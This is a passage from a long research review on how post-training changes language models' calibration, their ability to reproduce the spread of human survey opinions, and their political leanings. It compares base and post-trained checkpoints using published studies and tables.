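| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Calibration got worse after post-training in all six pairs, although accuracy rose in every one. The verdict is "amplified", though "introduced" would be nearly as fair for several pairs. The chat format accounts for about a sixth of the average increase in expected calibration error (ECE). Gemma 3 4B is an extreme case. It answered 58% of the questions correctly in the chat format, and a model with that accuracy that was certain of every answer would have an ECE of 0.42.

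The source of the error is different when models state their confidence in words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models each of the four options in turn and asked for a confidence percentage. The average ECE was 0.61 for the post-trained models in their chat format and 0.39 for the base models. Well over half of the error was therefore present before post-training, although they call post-training the root of the problem here too. The test is harsh, since three of every four options are wrong and a model that answered "90%" to everything would score 0.65. Still, a base model's calibrated token probabilities do not carry over to the percentages it writes.

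Post-trained models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. So some of the overconfidence depends on who seems to be speaking, and moving the answer to the user's turn reduced it without retraining.

### SFT or reinforcement learning?

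SFT minimises the same loss as pretraining, so under the theory it can preserve calibration. If the theory is correct about the cause, calibration should worsen mainly during DPO and reinforcement learning. Comparing checkpoints from each stage can test this.

The first such comparison matched the prediction. Nakkiran and colleagues followed Mistral-7B through SFT and then DPO, the training sequence that produced the assistant Zephyr. The base and SFT models were both better calibrated than the DPO model, which was badly miscalibrated. Liu had found that most of the loss of variety in this sequence also occurred during DPO.

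Llama-3.1-8B did not follow the pattern. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows reliability diagrams on MMLU for the base model and for versions trained with SFT, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that compares each sampled answer with others to the same question). The base model was well calibrated, but all three post-trained versions, including the SFT one, were overconfident. The paper gives no ECE for these versions, so it is hard to tell which method harmed calibration most.

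Other experiments suggest that the result depends on what the SFT data contain. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data from seven benchmarks, using SFT, GRPO or DPO. SFT cut the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so this shows that SFT can repair calibration rather than preserve it. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast. SFT lowered the ECE to about 7% on commonsense questions and 4% on content moderation, but GRPO left most confidences near 1, where they had been before training. SFT also improved calibration on data unlike the training set.

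*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on two general instruction datasets worsened models' calibration on exam questions. The paper attributes this partly to the difference between the training data and the exam questions. Label smoothing, which sets the training target for each correct token slightly below 100%, reduced calibration error for every model and dataset.

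SFT does not consistently improve or worsen ranking either. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, using a score that depends on whether better outputs receive higher confidence. The score got worse after SFT in 112 combinations and better in 104. Some of the starting models had already received instruction training, so not all of these comparisons start from a base model.

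These results fit the theory if one reads it narrowly. Minimising cross-entropy should calibrate a model on questions like those in its training data, but the theory does not cover other questions, and an instruction dataset may contain few exam questions. Overtraining is another possible cause. Nakkiran and colleagues note that developers of image classifiers often keep training after the loss on new examples starts to rise, which makes the classifiers overconfident. They add that developers of language models usually stop pretraining before that point. Several passes over a small SFT dataset could still make a language model overconfident in the same way. Testing an SFT model on questions held out from its own SFT data could tell these explanations apart. If the model were overconfident there too, a mismatch between training and test questions would not explain the overconfidence.

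The label "SFT" thus predicts calibration poorly, as it did variety. There is a stronger case that reinforcement learning harms calibration, because rewarding correct answers favours overconfidence even on the training questions.

### Is the information lost, or only the scale?

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported that a model trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated, but that a single temperature change corrected much of the miscalibration. This suggests that RLHF had preserved the information about uncertainty and distorted only its scale. In the example at the start of this section, a temperature of 2 removes the whole error by lowering the confidences from 0.98, 0.87 and 0.57 to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, assuming the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other three options.

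Real models come fairly close to this. Luo and colleagues used the correct answers to 30% of the MMLU questions to choose one temperature per model, then tested it on the rest. The first two columns below show the ECE before and after applying that temperature. The other two columns are for methods that use the base model instead of the correct answers.

| Post-trained model | Unadjusted | Temperature from correct answers | Base model, agreed questions only | Base model, full method |
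|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8% | 1.5% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7% | 2.3% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8% | 5.2% | 16.8% | 5.2% |

Fitting a single temperature for each model removed 78% to 86% of the calibration error, but the right temperature depends on the questions. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another, so they change the model's training instead. Post-training seems to stretch confidence by different amounts on different subjects, which one temperature can't fully correct. A user who doesn't know the right temperature for a question can't undo the distortion.

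Calibrating a post-trained model against its base model does not require knowing the correct answers. The simplest version picks the temperature at which the post-trained model's confidence best matches the base model's. When Luo and colleagues did this on all questions, the Llama model's ECE fell only from 10.8% to 10.3%. An earlier method uses only the questions on which the two models choose the same answer, because the base model's confidence in one answer is little help in calibrating confidence in a different one.

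Luo and colleagues compared the answer probabilities implied by each layer of the base and post-trained Llama models. When the models agreed on the answer, their layers also agreed closely, and the post-trained model mainly ended up more confident. When they disagreed, their probabilities diverged sharply at a middle layer. The full method therefore also matches a measure of how the model's support for its answer is distributed across the later layers. Its success supports the view that post-training inflates the model's confidence in answers it leaves unchanged and changes how the model reaches others. The base model can serve as a standard only where it is calibrated.

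ECE can't show whether information is lost, because a model that is equally confident in every answer can score zero. AUROC is a better measure for this because it ignores the scale of the confidence scores. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. The researchers drew 12 answers per question and measured confidence by how similar the answers were in meaning. They then repeated this with the 12 samples spread over several paraphrases of the question.

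| AUROC (%) | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one phrasing | 87.5 | 79.2 |
| TriviaQA, six phrasings | 88.1 | 83.6 |
| Natural Questions, one phrasing | 77.8 | 68.1 |
| Natural Questions, six phrasings | 77.9 | 73.1 |

When each question was worded only one way, the chat model's samples were much less informative than the base model's about which answers were right. Paraphrasing the questions hardly changed the base model's score but closed about half of the gap on both datasets. The chat model therefore still contained some of the missing information, but it appeared only in samples drawn from several wordings of a question.

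The rest of the deficit may be partly an artefact of sampling. If a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 0.99 and its answer to another 0.999, all 12 samples will usually agree on each question, so the two confidences look equal. Cox and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.6, which makes ties more common. Computing the probabilities directly might show a smaller deficit. The model that Xie and colleagues started from had an average AUROC of 0.81 on computed probabilities, even though it had been through reinforcement learning and was overconfident.

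Cox and colleagues warn that raising the temperature improves calibration but lowers accuracy. This is true of the temperature at which a model generates its answers, since more randomness produces more mistakes. Luo's correction changes only the confidence attached to the chosen answer, so accuracy stays the same.

The scale of stated confidence can improve even as its information declines. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards models for stating accurate confidence. Their ECE and Brier scores improved during training while their AUROC fell, so the stated numbers became more realistic on average but less useful for picking out mistakes. The models tried only a few different confidence values per question during this training. Starting with a round of SFT on stated confidence roughly doubled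 that number and improved all three measures.

Much of the damage post-training does to token probabilities looks like a change of scale, though the scale varies by subject. Samples from a single prompt lose more information, and this loss affects anyone who can see only a chatbot's text, even if the network's probabilities still hold the information.

### What good average calibration can hide

Suppose a base model has 70% confidence in each of its answers to a hundred science questions and a hundred history questions. If 90 of the science answers and 50 of the history answers are right, its overall accuracy is 70% and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though it is badly miscalibrated on both subjects. A political lean could also go undetected. If a model overrated claims that favour one party and underrated claims that favour the other by the same amount, the errors would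 cancel in the average. Separate reliability diagrams for each group of questions would reveal these errors, but only if the evaluator thought to group the questions that way.

The semantic tests also check calibration only for the top answer. A model can be right about how often "Paris" is correct and still divide the remaining probability wrongly among the other cities. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect their mechanism to calibrate the whole distribution, because the model would have to learn too many adjustments.

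They also expect exceptions on questions unlike the training corpus as a whole, such as those in TruthfulQA, which test common misconceptions. A base model that copies a widespread mistake from its corpus can have the lowest possible loss on that corpus and still be confidently wrong. Good calibration on trivia and school mathematics is therefore not evidence against such inherited skew. These tests don't cover opinion questions, because those have no right answer.

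## Whether base models match the spread of human opinion better

For opinion questions, the reference is the share of people who gave each answer. Some social scientists hope to use language models as cheap stand-ins for survey respondents, which requires a model to reproduce disagreement as well as the majority view. Base models often do this better than post-trained models, as one might expect given that post-training narrows outputs. But this is partly because a model that spreads its probability widely will score well on any question that divides people.

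### From a survey question to a distribution

The standard method comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). Its OpinionQA dataset contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked a panel of Americans. The prompt lists the options as A, B, C, etc., and ends where the answer should begin. The model's answer distribution is its probabilities for the letters, divided by their total. The human distribution is the weighted share of respondents who chose each option, either in the whole sample or in one of 60 demographic groups.

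Total variation distance works poorly when the answers form a scale. If everyone in a group answers "A great deal", a model that always answers "A fair amount" is nearly right and one that always answers "Not at all" is badly wrong, but both have a total variation distance of 1. Santurkar and colleagues therefore numbered the options and used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale the probability has to move. With N options, the alignment between a model and a group is the average over questions of

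1 − Wasserstein distance / (N − 1)

On a four-point scale, the first model above scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.

The study covered nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models most closely matched the opinions of people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-tuned models most closely matched those of liberal, educated and well-off people, while AI21's tuned model resembled the base models.

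| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The order of the groups by closeness to the model changed, but the tuned model was further from all of them, including liberals. It typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on one option, which is more agreement than any group of people shows. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common answer among liberals and moderates, as if everyone in those groups agreed. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of 99%.

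These results are mainly of historical interest. The models are old, and davinci may not be the parent of text-davinci-003, so this is not a clean paired comparison.

### A random answer can look moderate

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, doubted that such scores measure opinions at all. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, for which the US Census Bureau has answers from about 3.2 million people. People's answers divide evenly on some questions, such as sex, and unevenly on others, such as whether the respondent gave birth in the past year, but the entropy of a base model's answers hardly changed from one question to the next.

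The option letters and their order explained much of how the models answered. All of the models were biased for or against the option labelled "A", and small models often chose it almost regardless of the question. Asking each question with the options in every order and averaging the results corrects for this. For example, if a model gives 90% to whatever is labelled "A", it appears to be 90% in favour when "Yes" comes first and 10% in favour when "No" comes first, which averages to 50%.

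After this correction, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, regardless of model size. A model that answers uniformly gets its highest alignment score with whichever group is most evenly divided. In the Pew surveys, people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics give the answers closest to uniform within their categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had found poorly represented, give answers furthest from uniform. So the base models may have seemed to resemble low-income moderates only because they were answering nearly at random.

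Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held when the order of the options changed. That check can't rule out this explanation, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same link between alignment and a group's entropy before and after averaging over option orders.

In the invented town survey, a random guess of one third for each answer has a total variation distance of 0.07 from the townspeople's answers, closer than the base model's 0.27.

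Post-training made the answers vary more between questions, but in most models it did not bring them closer to the census. Only the largest models clearly improved, and even GPT-4 was closer to the census than to a uniform guess on just 6 of the 25 questions. But many of the base models in the study were small or old, and some probably could not handle the multiple-choice format. Newer base models do somewhat better than chance.

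### SimBench

The broadest comparison is by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*. They combined 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries, covering opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 questions with the answers of each dataset's whole population. The other has 6,343 cases that ask about a specific group, such as people aged 30 to 49. The score compares the model's error with that of a uniform guess:

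S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, uniform))

A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. But the denominator is zero when people are evenly split, so Hu and colleagues replace it with its average over all questions in the dataset. A uniform guess then still scores 0 on average, but it scores higher on questions where people are more evenly split.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a post-trained model from early 2025, scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9. Ten models scored below zero.

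Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of base and post-trained models on questions sorted by normalized entropy, which is the entropy of the human answers divided by its maximum. Where people nearly agreed, the post-trained models scored up to 40 points higher than their base models. This advantage shrank as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.942, and disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, or a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a question with two options. On more divided questions, the base models did better.

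The correlation is this strong partly because it was computed from averages over groups of questions. For individual questions, a regression on human entropy, the model and the dataset explains only 17% of the variation in error.

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the mode-seeking objective of reward training, discussed earlier. They use a mediation analysis to split the effect of post-training into a part that works through reduced entropy and a part that doesn't. In the first regression, post-training lowers the normalized entropy of a model's answers by 0.11. The second regression predicts the score from both entropy and post-training. In it, one more unit of entropy goes with 15.6 more points, and post-training adds 6.46 points at a given entropy. The effect through entropy is the product of −0.11 and 15.6, which is −1.74 points when calculated from the unrounded estimates. The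 total effect of post-training is therefore 6.46 − 1.74 = 4.72 points.

On this reading, post-training helps models simulate people, probably by making them better at following instructions, and this benefit outweighs the harm of narrowing their answers. But the base and post-trained models did different tasks.

### How much of the gain comes from the change of method?

In SimBench, Hu and colleagues had base models answer as a member of the group and read their answers from the probabilities of the option letters. They asked post-trained models to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option, and used the percentages the models wrote. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), another comparison of base and post-trained models for simulating opinions, also prompts post-trained models for whole-number percentages.

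There was a practical reason for this. When Hu and colleagues also scored several post-trained models using their letter probabilities, every one did much worse than with stated percentages, and many scored far below zero.

That check undermines the interpretation of the 6.46 points. The change from a base model's letter probabilities to a post-trained model's percentages has two steps:

total change = (post-trained letters − base letters) + (post-trained percentages − post-trained letters)

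Most of the base models scored above zero. If a post-trained model's letter probabilities score below zero, the score usually drops from the base model to the post-trained one, and the change of method then accounts for more than the entire net gain. The mediation analysis has no term for the method, so its "direct effect" combines the effect of post-training with that of the change of method. The two can't be separated exactly from the published figures, but the direct effect could come entirely from the better method.

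The scores at successive stages of OLMo-2 point the same way. Only the base column comes from letter probabilities.

| OLMo-2 size | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

The 13-billion-parameter model lost 34 points at SFT and regained 30 at DPO. The SFT checkpoint was probably bad at writing sensible percentages, since the model is unlikely to have lost its knowledge of human opinion and then regained it from preference data. The effect of post-training also varied with model size. Qwen2.5's score fell from 8.8 to −12.0 at 3 billion parameters but rose from 13.3 to 27.6 at 72 billion.

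The estimate of −1.74 has the same problem. For post-trained models, it uses the entropy of the percentages they wrote, which was only 0.11 lower than the entropy of the base models' letter probabilities. Letter probabilities after post-training are often far more concentrated, so the harm from narrowing would probably have looked larger if Hu and colleagues had used them throughout. The regression also assumes that extra entropy helps equally on all questions, although it should hurt on questions where nearly everyone agrees.

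This matters little to someone choosing a model for a simulation, because writing good percentages is a real benefit of post-training. It does matter for tracing a distortion to its source, and for that purpose the comparison lacks the base models' own stated percentages. These might well be poor, as base models' stated confidence percentages were in the calibration experiments.

### Do base models win by being flatter?

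Plotting two models' errors against human disagreement can show the same kind of crossover as in SimBench even if neither model's predictions vary with how divided people are. Suppose a base model always gives the more popular answer 60% probability and a post-trained model always gives it 85%. If people split 90 to 10, the base model is off by 0.30 and the post-trained model by 0.05. If people split 55 to 45, the errors are reversed.

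The town survey is a more extreme case. Suppose it belonged to a dataset in which a uniform guess is off by 0.335 on average, as in the general-population part of SimBench. The base model would score 19, well above the post-trained model's −49, but a uniform guess would score 80.

Hu and colleagues report that the base models' error fell as the entropy of human answers rose. The error of a uniform guess also falls, reaching zero when people are evenly split. Across both parts of SimBench, a uniform guess is on average 0.348 from the human answers, compared with 0.283 for the base version of OLMo-2-32B and 0.328 for that of Llama-3.1-70B. The base models' answers therefore reflect some information about people, but these averages don't show how much it helps on divided questions.

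A better test is to flatten each model's answer distribution as much as needed before comparing the two. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* for eight lines of open models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used two-option questions from OpinionQA, with prompts that described the respondent's age group or sex. For every checkpoint, they measured the probabilities of the option letters and averaged over both orders of the options, so neither the method nor the letters could favour one side.

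Without any adjustment, the base model fitted the human answers better in seven of the eight comparisons, though one of those differences was within the margin of error. The largest difference was for Qwen2.5, whose post-trained model had a cross-entropy loss 1.26 higher than the base model's. On another set of OpinionQA questions, a 50/50 guess had a loss of 0.693 and a perfect match would have had 0.582. The post-trained Qwen2.5 must therefore have done much worse than a 50/50 guess, which requires very confident answers on questions that divide people.

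Zhou and colleagues then fitted one temperature per checkpoint, using human answers to 84 questions, and compared the models on questions left out of the fit. The largest remaining difference was 0.005, so temperature accounted for nearly all of the base models' advantage. As with calibration on exam questions, post-training seems to have exaggerated the differences between probabilities more than it changed the information behind them. They did not sort the questions by how divided people were, so base models could still have a small advantage on the most divisive ones.

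Even after the adjustment, the post-trained models closed only 12% to 29% of the gap between a 50/50 guess and a perfect match on a set of questions about four other kinds of groups. Base models that fit about equally well after the same adjustment are probably not much better.

### Describing a spread without being able to produce it

If post-training mainly distorts the scale of single answers, a model might still contain a good estimate of how opinion is divided. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested this with GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point scales.

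The usual way to simulate a survey is to describe a respondent in the prompt, ask for that person's answer, and repeat the process for many invented respondents. With 100 respondents per question, the distribution of GPT-4o's answers was 0.46 from the real one in total variation distance. Asking the model once for the population's distribution, with no invented respondents, reduced the distance to 0.22. Simulated respondents modelled on people who had actually answered the survey did no better than invented ones (0.48). Asking for the distribution was more accurate even on the 25 questions where it did worst, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49 for simulated respondents.

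The simulated respondents hardly varied. The researchers asked each invented person each question 50 times, and 57% of the person-question pairs produced the same answer every time. A prompt that gives only six facts, such as age, income and party, describes thousands of people who disagree with one another, so a faithful simulation would have to vary its answers, even if each of them would answer consistently.

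The paper also has evidence that post-training causes this. The researchers asked OLMo-2 checkpoints to draw answers according to five stated distributions and measured the average distance from the target. The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Further training does not always increase the distance. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained from the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens of non-instruction text, was slightly closer to the targets than the base model (0.168 against 0.203), while the post-trained assistant was at 0.540. The researchers also added different proportions of the SFT update to the OLMo-2 base model's weights. The distance grew with the proportion, and it grew further when they applied 125% of the update.

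Those experiments stated the targets, so they required no knowledge of public opinion. The evidence that post-trained models still have information about the spread of opinion is that they describe it accurately, but the paper has no such descriptions from base models. The results therefore don't show whether post-training preserved an existing ability to report this information or added it.

*BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark of behavioral science tasks, found the same gap more widely. Most general-purpose models matched human distributions better when researchers asked them to state the distribution than when researchers sampled their answers. The main exceptions were models trained on records of human behaviour. Centaur-70B, a Llama model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated distributions. It also did relatively well in SimBench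 on questions that divide people. So fine-tuning can preserve the spread of answers if the training data contain it. This is consistent with the results from SFT datasets that included many solutions to each mathematics problem.

Varying the prompt recovers part of the lost spread. When the researchers randomly changed the order of the options, the wording and the position of the persona description, the simulated survey's distance from the real one fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Since these changes can also push answers towards uniform, they checked two smaller open models, where the combined answers were closer to the model's own description than to a uniform distribution.

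### Differences between groups

Matching a population's overall split is easier than predicting how groups within it differ. Santurkar and colleagues found that describing a group in the prompt only modestly improved most models' match with that group, and that the models still matched some groups better than others. In Hu and colleagues' SimBench, the five best models all scored lower when asked about a specific group than about the general population. The drop ranged from 1.2 points for men and women to 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ, so the typical drop is probably smaller. All five models were post-trained, so these results don't show whether their base models were any better.

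Zhou and colleagues checked both versions. They used Pew questions on which people's answers differ by religious attendance, marital status, volunteering or whether they live in a metropolitan area. To avoid selecting differences that arose by chance, they split the respondents in half and used the first half to select 141 statistically reliable differences of at least five percentage points. In the second half, 95% of these differences were in the same direction. A model only had to predict which of the two groups was more likely to give a certain answer, so guessing would be right half the time.

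| Model line | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 53.5% | 69.5% |
| Tülu 3 (same base model) | 53.5% | 61.0% |
| OLMo-3 | 60.3% | 56.7% |
| Mistral | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 62.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 63.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3 | 69.9% | 69.5% |

The base models recovered between 53.5% and 69.9% of the differences, and in three of the seven lines they were not reliably better than guessing. Post-training made a statistically significant difference only in Llama-3.1, where it helped. The models were therefore poor at group differences before post-training, and the verdict is "inherited unchanged" for most lines and "reduced" for Llama-3.1.

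Adjusting the temperature can't fix this, because it changes the size of the gap between two groups but not which group is ahead. This also makes the measurement useful for comparing checkpoints, since a base model doesn't score better just because its output distribution is flat.

A low score does not prove that the network lacks the information. In the experiment with varied prompts, simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the right direction on 64% of questions with a fixed prompt and on 76% with varied ones, so the network contained some information that a single wording did not bring out. Party also predicts opinion much better than marital status does. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters may contain less information about American churchgoers than larger ones do, though nobody seems to have run the same test on large base models.

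At the sizes tested, post-training removes a usable spread from a model's individual answers. Researchers can recover much of it by asking the model for percentages or by fitting a temperature to real survey data. But the base models mostly did not represent how groups differ reliably either, so going back to them will not solve that problem.

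## Where political and value leanings enter

A political lean shifts a model's answers in a particular direction, which a loss of variety or calibration need not do. Comparing an assistant with its base model can show whether the lean was there before post-training. To find out whether the base model copied the lean from its training text, researchers also have to measure the lean of that text.

### How political is the training text?

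Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled English documents, excluding code and mathematics, from the training data of three open models whose corpora do not overlap: Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2-11B and Pythia-12B. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with "neutral" including non-political text. The instructions defined left and right by American party politics, so "estate tax" counted as left-leaning vocabulary and "death tax" as right-leaning.

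| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining (Dolma 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, mid-training (Dolmino 3) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon2, pretraining (RefinedWeb) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining (the Pile) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and by much more in the post-training data. The left-to-right ratio rises because the right-leaning share falls by more than 80% from Dolma 3 to the SFT data, while the left-leaning share falls by about 40%. The data for the older Olmo 2 show the same pattern, with a ratio of about 2.8 in pretraining and 12 in SFT.

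The labels are imperfect. On human-classified news articles, the two language models correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which suggests that the true ratios are, if anything, higher. However, many documents are neutral, and mislabeling some of them as political could shift the ratios either way. A cruder check by news outlet also showed a left lean, but 74 of its 94 outlets were classified as left-leaning.

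Part of the lean in the SFT data may come from safety training. Two of the common topics among the data's political documents have keywords like "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respect", which you would expect from examples of an assistant declining an offensive request.

### Does a model lean the way its text leans?

To compare text with models, Ceron and colleagues scored both on eight policy issues, including social welfare, environmental protection, immigration and law and order. For the text, GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each document supported or opposed each policy, and the score was

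(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In RefinedWeb, for example, 2,044 documents supported a "liberal society" (such as civil rights and gender equality) and 641 opposed it, for a score of 0.52. On restricting immigration, 234 documents were in favor and 280 were opposed, for a score of −0.09.

The researchers tested the models on 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, such as a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. They put each statement in six wordings, combined each wording with 12 instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model whose answers were always on the same side of an issue would score 1 or −1.

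The eight text scores correlate strongly with the eight model scores. The correlation is 0.92 between the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3, 0.96 between the SFT checkpoint and the SFT data, and 0.93 between the DPO checkpoint and the DPO data. It is 0.88 for Falcon2 and 0.66 for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers. The Pythia correlation is not statistically significant. The Olmo 3 base model already leans the same way as the later checkpoints, mostly towards welfare, environmental protection and minority rights. The SFT data lean significantly further than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues.

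The natural interpretation is that the base model learns a skew from its training corpus and post-training amplifies it. If the corpus contains more support for environmental protection than opposition, a base model that fits it well should predict support more often, and SFT on even more lopsided text should push the model further in that direction.

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation can't establish this. The correlation is also imprecise because it rests on eight data points, and the 95% interval for the Olmo 3 base model runs from 0.62 to 0.99.

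A shared left-wing lean can also be enough to produce a high correlation. Support is the left-wing position on four of the issues and the right-wing position on the other four, so any text and any model that both lean left will tend to have the same four positive and four negative scores. A model that leaned left equally strongly on all eight issues would correlate with RefinedWeb at about 0.91, judging by the published counts for that corpus, which may come from an earlier round of the analysis. Falcon2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, scored 0.88. The result is therefore good evidence that models and text lean the same way, but weak evidence that a model follows its text issue by issue. It also doesn't show that a model matches its own corpus in particular, since the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average.

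Measuring how much post-training amplifies the lean is harder still. Doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged, so the rise from 0.92 to 0.96 does not measure amplification. The scores themselves are stronger after post-training, but base models often answer such questions inconsistently. If a base model answered at random half the time and scored 0.6 the rest of the time, its overall score would be 0.3. Post-training could then double the score just by teaching the model to answer the question.

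Only Olmo 3 has public data and checkpoints for the later stages, but its Instruct version also went through the Think version's SFT, on reasoning data that Ceron and colleagues did not classify.

### Survey respondents or training text?

Even if models and text both lean left, many people do too, and a model's answers might match those people's views as closely as they match the corpus. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) compared models with both people and text. They asked eight post-trained models about 32 US Supreme Court cases, including whether states could prohibit religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. At least 1,500 Americans had answered each question in an earlier survey. Xu and colleagues also searched five corpora for keywords from each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported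 the Court's decision.

Only two of the models, both from the first OLMo generation, had trained on exactly the corpus that the researchers searched. Their answers correlated with that corpus at 0.57 (the SFT version) and 0.63 (the Instruct version). For both models, this correlation was significantly stronger than the correlations with Democrats, Republicans and the public as a whole. The researchers compared the correlations using the Williams test, which accounts for the fact that they all involve the same model's answers.

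This partly answers the objection to the eight-issue correlation. If the models and the corpus shared only a general left lean, the models should have matched Democrats about as well as they matched the text.

But here too, the match isn't specific to a model's own training text. GPT-4o, whose training data are secret, also matched three of the open corpora better than it matched people. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation was 0.53 with an approximation of its corpus and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could easily be noise. The multilingual model BLOOMZ matched none of the corpora that approximate its training data. Llama 3 70B also rated the documents, so its own leanings could have skewed the ratings and made the text seem closer to the models than it is. Its ratings agreed reasonably well with a human annotator's (rank correlation 0.68).

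The study can't show when the match arose, because it included no base models. Xu and colleagues found no significant link between the OLMo models' answers and their post-training data, but this is weak evidence against a link, because the SFT data had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the preference data for only 10.

### What SFT and preference data change

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured models' stances repeatedly during post-training. They asked 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Averaging these estimates gives three probabilities per topic for each model.

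In one study, researchers ran SFT on four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 lines, using one of two datasets in each run. WildChat contains real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by text-davinci-003. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from Llama 3 3B by 0.38, and nearly all of the change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

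These shifts match the training data, as expected from the SFT loss. Among the relevant examples, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals, so the neutrality a model learned from WildChat came largely from another assistant's refusals.

Preference training then changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with DPO, PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm for RLHF) and SimPO (simple preference optimization, a variant of DPO that does not use the starting checkpoint as a reference). In both datasets, the preferred and rejected responses usually take the same side and differ in style, so they contain little information about which side to take. On climate action, however, PPO raised support by 0.20 and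 SimPO by 0.27. Both shifts are larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration, so the paper's description of the drift as "minimal" understates the change on some topics.

To see whether sharper contrasts would matter, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one response that supports a position and one that opposes it. When the supportive response was preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO by 0.15 and PPO not at all. When the opposing response was preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, perhaps because the model rarely opposed immigration after SFT.

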